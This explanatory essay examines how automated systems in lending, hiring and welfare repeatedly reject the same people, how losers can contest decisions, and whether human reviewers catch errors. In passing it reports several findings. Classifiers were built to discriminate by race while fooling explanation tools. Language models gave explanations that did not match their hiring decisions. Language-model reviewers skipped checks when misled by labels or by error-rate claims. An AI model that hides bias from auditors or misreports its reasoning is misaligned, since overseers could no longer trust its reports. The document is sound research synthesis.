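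Hedden and Raghavan reply that when the number of places is fixed, a shared system excludes no more people than separate ones. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, a given candidate misses out when she comes last, which happens in two of the six possible orders, or one in three. If each firm has its own ranking, she misses out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, which is also one in three.

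This is a good reply for an entrance test with 100 places, because 100 people get in however the universities choose them. It is less convincing for loans. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to lending because creditors have roughly a fixed amount of money to lend. But a bank that finds another sound borrower can often raise the money, and a loan for a plumber's van usually doesn't reduce what others can borrow. Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate systems would give more people a job if firms hired everyone above a fixed cut-off, but object that this assumes extra jobs, which is less realistic than assuming extra loans.

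A shared system may also choose worse candidates for a fixed number of places. Hedden and Raghavan describe a model from Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) in which two firms each hire one person. Each firm can use its own ranking method or a more accurate shared one. In some cases, each firm does better with the shared method whatever the other does, yet the two people they hire are worse on average than if both firms had used their own methods. This can happen because two independent rankings together contain more information than one ranking used twice.

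That loss may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in a hiring market of this general kind and concludes that shared systems don't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But even when total welfare falls little, the same few people can bear most of the losses.

### Evidence from hiring

The pymetrics data show how often one supplier's software rejects the same person repeatedly. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and the company builds a model for each client, based partly on how the client's current employees play. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, the software rejected 4%, or about 21 people, from all ten. The evidence is firmer for people who applied to four positions, because there were 35,712 of them. The software rejected 10% of them from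 all four. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline that allowed for differences between positions, and they also found that more people were rejected from every position than chance would produce.

Most of these people faced a different model each time, but the models judged the same stored results because applicants can take the tests only once every 330 days. For comparison, the researchers analysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, and found that total rejections matched what independent decisions would produce.

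The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The economists designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing, but real applicants differ in ability, so even independent employers would repeatedly reject the weakest. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of ability, so they can't say how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes. People's errors can also overlap. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with non-native accents. Neither trait would show up in an invented written application.

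The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. In a more realistic simulation, in which people applied only to positions linked to those they had actually chosen, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. This suggests that relying on one supplier makes a job search longer for some people but doesn't shut them out of work.

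In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten language models from ten companies to see whether different suppliers' models would make different mistakes. Each model repeatedly chose between two invented candidates for a job, and the researchers varied one candidate's apparent race, sex and age. They counted that candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. If each model had independently had an even chance of preferring the rival, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded.

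The researchers tested each model before and after post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give useful answers. The exclusion rate rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Much of the increase appears to come from the models agreeing more about job-related qualities such as skills, so some of the extra rejections may be right. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of candidates over 40 and 14.5% of those under 40. This gap is harder to justify, because the researchers changed only the graduation date. The models were all small enough to run on one high-end chip, and the candidates had simplified profiles instead of full CVs, so the exact rates may not apply to the systems employers use.

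### Varying the systems or limiting market share

Using different systems helps only if they make different mistakes. In simulations, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found somewhat more exclusion when every firm used one company's models, or the latest models, than when firms picked models at random. But post-trained models from ten suppliers still agreed far more often than they would by chance. Bone and colleagues recommend that firms post-train models on their own data instead of the same public datasets.

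Decision-makers could instead combine several assessments into one. If three independent assessors each wrongly reject 20% of capable people, a majority vote wrongly rejects 10.4%. In simulations by Hedden and Raghavan, firms that shared an average of many independent estimates hired better people than firms that each relied on their own estimate. But if all ten banks adopted the majority vote, every bank would refuse the same 10.4% of capable people. Gathering independent assessments would also remove much of the saving that makes automation attractive.

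Creel and Hellman propose a legal limit to keep any one company or algorithm from dominating hiring or lending. This would stop ten banks from buying the same score from one agency. But limiting market share is a poor way to prevent systems from repeatedly rejecting the same people. The pymetrics models all came from one supplier, yet each of the 939 applicants got a recommendation from at least one of them. The ten language models came from ten suppliers and often rejected the same people. Bommasani and colleagues therefore warn that market concentration is not an accurate measure of repeated rejection.

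A regulator could measure directly how often lending systems reject the same people by sending the same test files to every major system and counting the files that all of them reject. If the set included files from past borrowers who had repaid their loans, the regulator could also see how many of those borrowers were wrongly rejected. But some bank had once accepted each of those borrowers, so the test would still miss anyone whom every bank had always refused.

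### Drawing lots near the cut-off

Randomisation can make it less likely that one system's error leads every bank to refuse the same borrower, even if all the banks keep using that system. Suppose ten banks use a system that wrongly scores a capable borrower just below the cut-off, and each bank approves one in five applicants at random from those just below it. The chance that all ten refuse her falls from 100% to about 11%. The banks need to draw separately to get this result. If the supplier drew once and sent every bank the same result, the chance that they all refuse her would be 80%.

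A university with 100 places could admit the top 80 candidates outright and draw lots among the next 40 for the other 20. This guarantees places for the clearly strongest candidates, unlike a lottery among everyone above a minimum standard.

Scholars disagree about whether fairness requires a lottery. The philosopher John Broome argues that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it, and that people with slightly weaker claims should still have some chance. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that people with weaker claims should get a chance, and suggest that fairness may just require giving it to whoever has the strongest claim. This disagreement matters less near a cut-off, because the system often can't determine whose claim is stronger.

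Drawing lots also works as an experiment, because it gives a bank some of the repayment records it otherwise lacks. Hedden and Raghavan regard the lack of such experiments as perhaps the most compelling objection to shared systems. In their simplest simulation, people repeatedly chose whichever of two options had the better record so far. When everyone shared one record, an option that had bad luck early could lose all its users and never improve its record. Groups with separate records identified the better option more often.

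Random approval costs a bank money when the borrower defaults, so the range should be narrow and the loans small at first. Drawing lots would be indefensible in targeting, where a commander who can't tell whether someone is a fighter should hold fire.

Drawing lots near the cut-off also doesn't help someone whom the system mistakenly scores far below it. If the plumber's credit file contains someone else's bankruptcy, every bank that reads the file may refuse her by a wide margin. She needs to find the mistake and get it corrected.

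## Checking whether the loser can challenge the result

Suppose a plumber is refused a loan because her credit file contains someone else's bankruptcy. To put this right, she must learn that software scored her, find out that the bankruptcy lowered her score, see the file, reach someone who can change the decision, and get the money while she can still use it. If each of these five steps works for 80% of the people who reach it, only about 33% of wrongly refused borrowers get a remedy.

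### Where challenges fail

| Step | How it fails | What a regulator would see |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a system was used | The refusal letter doesn't mention the software | Refused applicants believe that a person read their files |
| The reasons | The organisation keeps no record of how the system reached the result | Staff cannot reconstruct last month's decisions |
| Access to the data | The loser cannot see the record that the system used | People discover errors by accident, often through another organisation |
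| A reviewer with power to reverse | The reviewer runs the same system again or just confirms its output | Reviewers uphold test cases that contain deliberate mistakes |
| A remedy in time | The correction comes after the course has begun or the tenant has lost her home | Successful appeals often end in an apology or compensation |

In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) found support for similar steps in responses to an AI ethics framework that the Australian government proposed in 2019. The framework listed contestability as a separate principle, and 65 of the 116 published submissions mentioned it or related ideas such as appeals and redress. Most of these submitters envisaged using the processes that already exist for human decisions, such as complaints, ombudsmen and courts. They wanted a clear route to a review, but none described one in detail. Academics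 and companies wrote most of the submissions, so the analysis provides little evidence of what losers want.

Many losers never reach a reviewer. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users. Of these, 230 had appealed against a platform's decision, and many of them had trouble, for example because they got no instructions or no reply. Another 245 had not appealed, and some of them didn't know how to or expected no response. A low number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that a system makes few mistakes.

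Government decisions can fail at the first two steps even where the law demands fair procedure. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) described a US programme that labelled air travellers as terrorists without notifying them. Some innocent people lost child-support cases by default because they never learned that a program had identified them as owing money. The benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision, so officials couldn't give claimants the real reasons.

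Programmers also changed rules when translating them into code. A claimant could meet the published conditions and still lose under a condition that no legislature had adopted. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* recommends letting claimants present relevant facts that the software left out. For example, if the law provides a benefit for "medical necessity", the software's criteria should not be the only way to prove it.

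Finding a faulty rule in code takes an expert, and Citron explains why a US court would probably not grant a claimant one. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges weigh the person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the cost of the extra procedure. If an expert costs $50,000 and the claimant stands to lose $3,000, the expense looks unreasonable in her case alone. But if the same fault affects 2,000 people, they lose $6 million in total, and correcting the code once helps them all. Citron therefore wants judges to count the benefit across every case the software will decide.

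Her argument works best for software that follows written rules, because an expert can find the faulty rule. A model that learned from past cases may contain no such rule to find.

### What an explanation can and can't show

Organisations can generate explanations for these models, but the explanations may not identify what drove the output. A popular method called LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's file, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula approximates how the model responds to small changes to her file, but it isn't the calculation that produced her score. If income and postcode tend to change together, the formula may attribute the effect of one to the other.

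A dishonest lender could exploit this. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that discriminated by race on real files but not on the artificial ones that two explanation tools generated, so the tools attributed the decisions to innocent factors. Language models can explain their decisions in writing, but in the CV tests by Roy and colleagues, the explanations often didn't match the decisions.

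A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different result, such as "you would have got the loan if you earned €3,000 more". If the lender calculates it with the real model, the statement is true of that model and gives the borrower something to aim for. It can also expose a mistake, because someone who never went bankrupt will notice if the explanation mentions a bankruptcy. But most refusals have many possible counterfactuals, so a lender can mention income and leave out the bankruptcy.

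*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes contestability from recourse, which assumes that a loan refusal was right and shows the borrower how to change the result. Someone who contests a refusal claims that it was wrong, and the paper defines two ways a refusal can be wrong.

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the chance *q* that a borrower will repay, based on the details on file, and lends if *q* is above a threshold *t*. Let *p* be the actual chance of repayment for people with the borrower's true details. The bank's decision is "epistemically incorrect" if *p* and *q* fall on different sides of *t*. It is "normatively incorrect" if the bank refuses someone who would have repaid, or lends to someone who defaults.

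If *t* is 90%, the plumber's true details might give her a 95% chance of repaying, but the false bankruptcy lowers the model's estimate to 60%, so refusing her is epistemically incorrect. Another applicant's details might correctly give her an 80% chance. The bank follows its policy when it refuses her, but if she would have repaid, the refusal is normatively incorrect, and she can't prove that with anything in her file.

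A counterfactual rarely proves either kind of error. Suppose the bank would refuse someone who earns €30,000 but approve an otherwise identical person who earns €30,100. If one of those decisions is wrong, it could be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that common explanation methods, even combined with human intuition, can reveal only that there is an error somewhere near the borrower's case.

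They identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision-maker to reverse a decision by its own standards:

- **False information:** the file contains a mistake, and correcting it would change the result.
- **Overlooked evidence:** a fact that the model didn't consider outweighs its prediction. A student accused of cheating might have dated drafts of her essay.
- **Conflicting models:** other models with equally good support would have reached a different result.

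The loser can rarely get the third kind of evidence herself, because she would need other models and the data to train them. This evidence is also less useful when the number of places is fixed. If equally good models disagree about which of two candidates should get the last place, their disagreement casts as much doubt on the winner's claim as on the loser's rejection. That is a better reason to draw lots than to give the loser the place.

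### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare-benefits affair

Robodebt, an Australian system that didn't need AI, compared welfare payments with tax records and demanded repayment of supposed debts. The law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the system often divided annual income evenly across 26 fortnights. A cleaner who earned A$26,000 in six months and then honestly claimed benefits for the next six would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the system could treat her benefits as overpaid.

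When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

People could appeal, and some won. Lyons and colleagues recount that a tribunal overturned debts because the system itself was faulty, yet the government kept using the system. The government conceded that it was unlawful only after a class action had begun. Many of those affected never contested their debts.

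A ban limited to AI would not have stopped Robodebt. Automation made the scheme much larger, because the government could send out demands without the checks that staff had previously made. But the averaging caused the false debts, and a clerk working by hand would have made the same mistake more slowly. Officials chose to treat an average as proof of debt and to make people disprove it, although the law put the burden of proof on the government. In 2023, a royal commission reported that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan would require a change in the law.

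In the Dutch affair, the tax authority used a model from 2013 to help select which childcare benefit applications staff would check. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory and, in 2021, fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

The size of the penalty resulted from the law and how people interpreted it. Officials took the law to mean that parents who couldn't account for a small part of their childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit. A parent who received €10,000 might have to repay all of it because she couldn't prove that she had paid €500 herself. The Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, upheld this interpretation until October 2019.

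Officials also targeted some families without relying on the model. In 2017, the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families who had lost their benefits after officials began to suspect their childminding agency. A parliamentary committee called the wider affair an "unprecedented injustice" in 2020 and criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

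Humans decided the parents' cases, and the parents had a right to go to court, but for years the judges applied the same harsh rule as the officials, which made parents repay everything over a small discrepancy. Removing the model would have eliminated one source of discrimination, but parents would still have faced this rule.

### Designing a right to contest

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that US law should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, in addition to rules that regulate whole systems. They classify ways of contesting decisions by whether the law sets precise rules or broad standards, and by whether it emphasises procedure or also gives the loser a substantive right.

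When the GDPR permits a fully automated decision because of a contract or the person's consent, it gives that person the right to human intervention, to state their view and to contest the result. But it doesn't specify how the organisation must review the decision. The US Fair Credit Billing Act is much more precise. When a customer disputes a credit-card charge in writing, the card company normally has 30 days to acknowledge the complaint and at most 90 days to resolve it. The company can't try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime.

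A similar pause would have protected people who disputed a Robodebt demand. It would be less useful for an entrance test, because the university has to fill its places before term begins. The Act also lists what counts as a billing error, such as a charge for goods that never arrived. An exam board would find it harder to list every way a mark can be wrong.

Appeals can help people other than the person who appeals because, as Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) note, challenges can reveal systemic errors. This matters most for errors that do the organisation little harm. Citron observes that officials might study a screening program that misses a terrorist, but probably won't study one that flags a four-year-old.

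Lyons and colleagues cite the AI Now Institute's finding that governments have also used appeals as an excuse to resist oversight and reform, claiming that ordinary appeals are enough to correct errors. Lyons and colleagues call contestability "the last line of defence" and recommend independent oversight and audits as well. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes recognising groups' right to contest AI systems. A group challenge could have helped the five rejected candidates in the invented admissions round, who had no faulty mark of their own to contest.

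### Whether a right of appeal makes decisions seem fairer

Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people how fair they found algorithmic loan decisions in an invented scenario. The researchers varied whether the process included an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest the result. A way to contest the result made the process seem fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight did. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) suggests that merely having human oversight may not be enough to make a process seem fair.

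The design of the appeal also affects how fair people think the process is. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) notes that people see an appeal as less fair when the original decision-maker hears it than when someone new does. It also cites a laboratory experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019), in which groups that used an algorithm to divide goods among their members found the division fairer when they could adjust it together. That result may not apply to an entrance test, because 1,000 candidates can't negotiate over 100 places.

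These experiments measured how fair a process seemed, and nobody in the loan experiment lost a real loan. An employer that offered appeals but rejected every one could still seem fairer to applicants who had never appealed. A regulator should therefore also check how often reviewers correct known mistakes.

### Whether a person must answer for a grave decision

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka argues that people can deserve a human decision even when an AI system would reach the same conclusion as human experts. She draws on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect people deserve simply as human moral agents. She thinks a judge who sentences someone to life in prison should appreciate what the sentence means for that person's life and take responsibility for it. She argues that AI systems can't do this because, among other things, they lack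 self-consciousness and don't share our vulnerability. An official who merely reports a system's output doesn't do it either.

If Susienka is right, this reason for a ban would apply even to a system that made fewer errors than any person. But it covers only some decisions. Her main examples are judges and doctors, who have special duties to the people they decide about. The argument is weaker for an examiner who marks anonymous essays. She also accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option, such as for a defendant who has faced biased judges, and she wants public debate to determine where the right applies.

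Farooqui argues in *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* (2026) that the right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights implicitly requires a human judge. He would still allow AI tools in court if a person had the final authority.

In *What Machines Shouldn't Do*, Scott Robbins argues that machines shouldn't make evaluative decisions, such as whether someone is suspicious, partly because nobody can check whether the machine got them right. So the loser can't point to a fact that would prove the machine wrong. People's evaluative decisions are also hard to check, but the loser can at least ask a person to defend the standard she used.

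One reply to these arguments is that human institutions often fail to meet the same standards. *Taming the Digital Leviathan* argues that critics of automation should weigh human failure against machine failure. The bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues, for example, generally decided before the hearing began. People who decide about strangers also rely on generalisations, so Susienka's objection that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case" applies to them too.

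Susienka could answer that judges still have a duty even if they often neglect it, and that automating their decisions would mean giving up on improving the judges. That is a fair answer, but if judges often neglect their duty, a ban on AI wouldn't be enough, because it would only ensure that a person decides. To give the loser what Susienka has in mind, a rule would have to require a named official to read the file, explain the decision to the loser and take responsibility for it.

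## Checking whether a human reviewer is enough

Rules that stop short of a ban usually let a system take part as long as a person examines its output and can change it, which is much less than requiring a named official to answer for the decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) analysed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals of this kind. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed that staff could use their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without defining it. None required an agency to test beforehand whether its staff could oversee the system.

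### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the bank that refused the plumber has an employee review each refusal. To catch the false bankruptcy, she needs information the software lacks, perhaps from a court record or a phone call to the plumber. She needs time to get it, and she needs to know how to judge a borrower herself. She also needs the authority to grant the loan and a manager who won't penalise her for disagreeing with the software.

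A reviewer who has no extra information has to predict better than the software. Green points out that organisations usually adopt such systems because they predict better than the staff, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions. The better bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues seem to have succeeded because they used facts the algorithm didn't have.

Expertise makes reviewers less likely to defer to machines, but experts still do. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3%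 and 45.5%.

Time pressure may make reviewers' mistakes bigger. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who were under time pressure gave in to wrong AI advice about as often as experts who weren't, but their estimates were further from the truth. Some outputs also take longer to check, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

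Authority is the easiest of these conditions to meet, since judges and caseworkers can usually override a score already. Penalties for using that authority can be subtle. Some US agencies require staff to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes it easier to agree with the score than to override it.

Rewards for accuracy can help. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people who earned money for correct answers asked for AI advice less often and answered more accurately. But they still hardly ever said "I don't know" when AI advice was available. A bank that wants its loan reviewers to admit doubt should give them someone to pass cases to when they are unsure.

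### When review adds errors

In an invented example, a system gives the wrong answer in 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. A reviewer corrects 30 of those errors, which leaves 70, but she also wrongly overturns 5% of the 900 correct answers, which adds 45. Her review raises the total number of errors from 100 to 115.

Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its correct results that she wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

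*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*)

Here the left side is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3% of all cases, and the right side is 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%. The reviewer would reduce errors if she corrected more than 45 of the 100 mistakes, or if she overturned fewer than 30 correct results.

A worse system would also reverse the result. With the same reviewer, the break-even point is an error rate of about 14%. If a new version of the system errs in only 20 of 1,000 cases, she corrects six errors and adds 49, so the total more than triples to 63. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) presents a model of AI-assisted research that likewise implies human oversight is most valuable where the language model is weakest. So a review process that once helped can become harmful when the supplier improves the software.

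An auditor can spot the problem without all three numbers. In a yes-or-no decision, every override either removes an error or creates one, so a reviewer reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. The reviewer in the example made 75 overrides, and 40% of them were right.

This count treats all errors as equally bad. The review could still be worthwhile if the 30 corrected errors were needless jailings and the 45 new ones were missed court dates.

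### How well people review AI advice

Green concludes that the vast majority of research shows people can't reliably oversee algorithms. Police officers in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining an algorithm's advice did not solve the problem, and sometimes made people trust wrong advice more. There are exceptions, such as Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an evaluation Green cites found that child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

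*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested human review in hiring and lending. The researchers had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much borrowed money to repay. They then trained models to predict how well these "applicants" had done. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" models ignored both characteristics.

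Next, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third had advice from a fair model and a third from a generic one. The professionals earned more if an applicant they had chosen performed well. The researchers told those with a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair models than the generic ones. Those who worked alone favoured women. With a fair model, the professionals favoured neither sex, and with a generic model they favoured men. The generic model's discrimination therefore affected their choices despite the warning. Yet the professionals chose the applicant the model preferred only about 55% of the time, even when it gave that applicant a clearly better grade. Most would have earned more by always following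 the advice, and the authors describe the result as algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

The professionals saw only the information the models had used, so they lacked the first thing a reviewer needs. The experiment is strong evidence against having someone approve scores on a screen, but weaker evidence against having a reviewer who can interview the applicant. In follow-up interviews, some participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, so a bank that wants its staff to correct discrimination has to tell them it is part of their job.

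Another hiring experiment found much greater deference. University of Washington researchers had participants choose three of five candidates to interview, sometimes with simulated AI advice that favoured one race (HRD, *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*). According to *BiasLab* (2026), people chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, but without AI advice they chose each group equally often. The qualified candidates had equal credentials, so their files gave participants little reason to reject the advice.

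Several recent trials of language-model advice come from medicine, where experts can score the answers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Doctors given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free recommendations. The trial had no group without AI advice, so it can't show whether doctors would have done better without the flawed recommendations.

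Doctors also ignore good advice from AI. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone scored higher than the doctors. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a similar result for 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but they gave its advice too little weight, so it did not improve their accuracy on average.

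Wrong advice does less damage when it is rare and experts are good at rejecting it. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (about 2%). By the study's strict definition, its wrong advice harmed the pathologist's answer in only 12. The ChatGPT trial, by contrast, put errors in half of the cases. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias seems to vary by task, interface and accountability, so an exam board can't assume its reviewers will err at the rate found in a hospital study.

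### Comparing four designs

**The human judges first.** The reviewer records her own answer before she sees the system's. Green calls this approach promising because it stops people from starting with the machine's answer. But Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, found no clear advantage in a randomised trial with 70 US doctors. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Doctors who used only conventional resources scored 75%. The AI on its own did at least as well as either group that used it, so the trial is weak evidence of how doctors would cope with a system that is often wrong.

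Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer also doesn't stop people from abandoning a correct judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts first judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, then saw the AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. These switches corrected 29 mistakes but replaced 38 correct answers with wrong ones, so the advice made the experts slightly less accurate.

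In a **blind second opinion**, the person and the system each judge the case without seeing the other's answer, and someone else settles any disagreement. Suppose the system errs in 100 of 1,000 cases and a human examiner independently errs in 20% of them. They disagree in 260 cases, and in another 20 they agree on the wrong answer. Improving on the system alone is demanding, because whoever settles the disagreements must get more than 180 of the 260 right, the number they would get by always siding with the system.

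The evidence for this design is mostly indirect. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but its analysis still seemed to follow those answers. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) cites a test in which language models reviewed computer code that had misleading labels. Removing the labels restored the models' ability to find faults, but warning the models about the labels did not. Both results suggest that an organisation should hide the first answer from the second assessor instead of asking the assessor to ignore it.

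**Review of doubtful cases only.** Suppose the system marks 200 of the 1,000 cases as doubtful, and these contain 60 of its 100 errors. If the reviewer from the earlier example keeps the same rates, she corrects 18 errors and overturns seven correct results. Total errors fall from 100 to 89 because the system is wrong in 30% of the cases she now reviews. In practice, doubtful cases may be harder for her too, so her rates could get worse.

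Pranav Rajpurkar, who leads a medical AI lab at Harvard, proposes a version of this in which AI reads the cases it is confident about and clinicians handle the rest. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* presents this as a proposal, not a tested system. The weakness of this approach is that nobody reviews the AI's confident mistakes. For example, if the plumber's file contains someone else's bankruptcy, the software may predict with high confidence that she won't repay.

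A related design has a person review every case but signals which ones may need closer attention. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors reviewed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained errors in three of them. Some doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a coloured warning light based on ratings from three language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence here that a change in design can improve review. But the design relies on other models to detect the mistake, and Bone and colleagues found that the ten models they tested often made the same choices.

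An organisation can test a reviewer by adding cases with known answers to their workload and removing them before they affect anyone. For example, an exam board could include essays that several examiners have already marked, and show the reviewer a wrong mark from the software on some and the right mark on others. The board needs both, because a reviewer who rejected every mark would catch all the wrong ones.

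This mainly measures review, though it may also keep reviewers alert. *Counting the Bandages* tested how expectations affect checking, using a language model as the reviewer. When the researchers told the model that 3% of drafts were wrong, when in fact 30% were, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When they told it the true figure, it looked something up in every review. People may behave differently, but an agency should at least avoid giving its reviewers an inflated accuracy figure. The paper also cites evidence that planted errors can make detection look better than it is, and that people miss more errors when errors are rare. A 90% catch rate on obvious mistakes is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many subtle ones reviewers will catch.

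### Signs that review is nominal

Review is nominal when a person approves each result but rarely judges it herself. If a bank gives one employee 1,000 files in an eight-hour day, she has about 29 seconds for each. The doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues averaged about 11 minutes per case. Short approval times are also a concern in military targeting.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to find out |
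|---|---|---|
| The override rate is close to zero | The system is rarely wrong | Plant cases with known errors |
| The reviewer spends seconds on each case | The cases are simple | Time the same staff on similar cases without the system |
| The reviewer sees only the system's output | Someone else has already checked the file | Ask who checked it and what that person could change |
| Only overrides require a written reason | The agency wants to prevent biased overrides | Ask for reasons in a random sample of approvals |

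Some regulators' guidance treats decisions as solely automated if people agree with the system too often. This catches the clearest cases of rubber-stamping, but requiring a minimum rate of overrides would be a mistake. If a system errs in 1% of cases, a perfect reviewer overrides 1% of its results, and a reviewer who has to override 5% must overturn correct ones. Frequent overrides don't prove that review works either. Angelova and colleagues found that most of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

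Proving in court that a review failed is harder. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a claimant must show what the unbiased outcome would have been, which people may disagree about when fairness is at stake. It concludes that expert testimony is the only viable method for now. A legal duty to keep records of review times, overrides and planted tests would give those experts evidence to use.

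Human review in name only can also shift blame. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. Green argues that the vendors and police leaders were more responsible, because they had chosen to use a system that the chief admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

### What to do when review fails

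An agency whose reviewers add nothing could remove either the reviewers or the system. To choose, it needs to know how well its staff decide without the system.

Suppose the staff make 150 errors in 1,000 cases on their own, the system makes 100, and the system with a reviewer makes 115. Keeping the reviewer for appearances would give 15 more people a wrong result. This is a reason to automate fully, as long as accuracy is the right standard and people who lose have a working appeal. Green accepts decisions made mainly or only by an algorithm where the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion.

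If the staff make only 80 errors on their own, the same failure is a reason to bar the system. Even successful review may not justify using a bad system. If the system makes 200 errors, the reviewer from the earlier example reduces them to 180, but staff who make 150 errors on their own would do better.

Some decisions require discretion or a person who takes responsibility. If human review fails to provide these, that is a reason for a ban even if the system is more accurate. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing, provided that the scores did not determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it can't change the sentence, and raises the court's own concerns if it can. Susienka's argument leads to a similar conclusion, because a judge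 who merely defers to a score hasn't taken responsibility for the sentence. A ban would have to keep the score from the judge, because barring AI only from deciding alone would not solve these problems.

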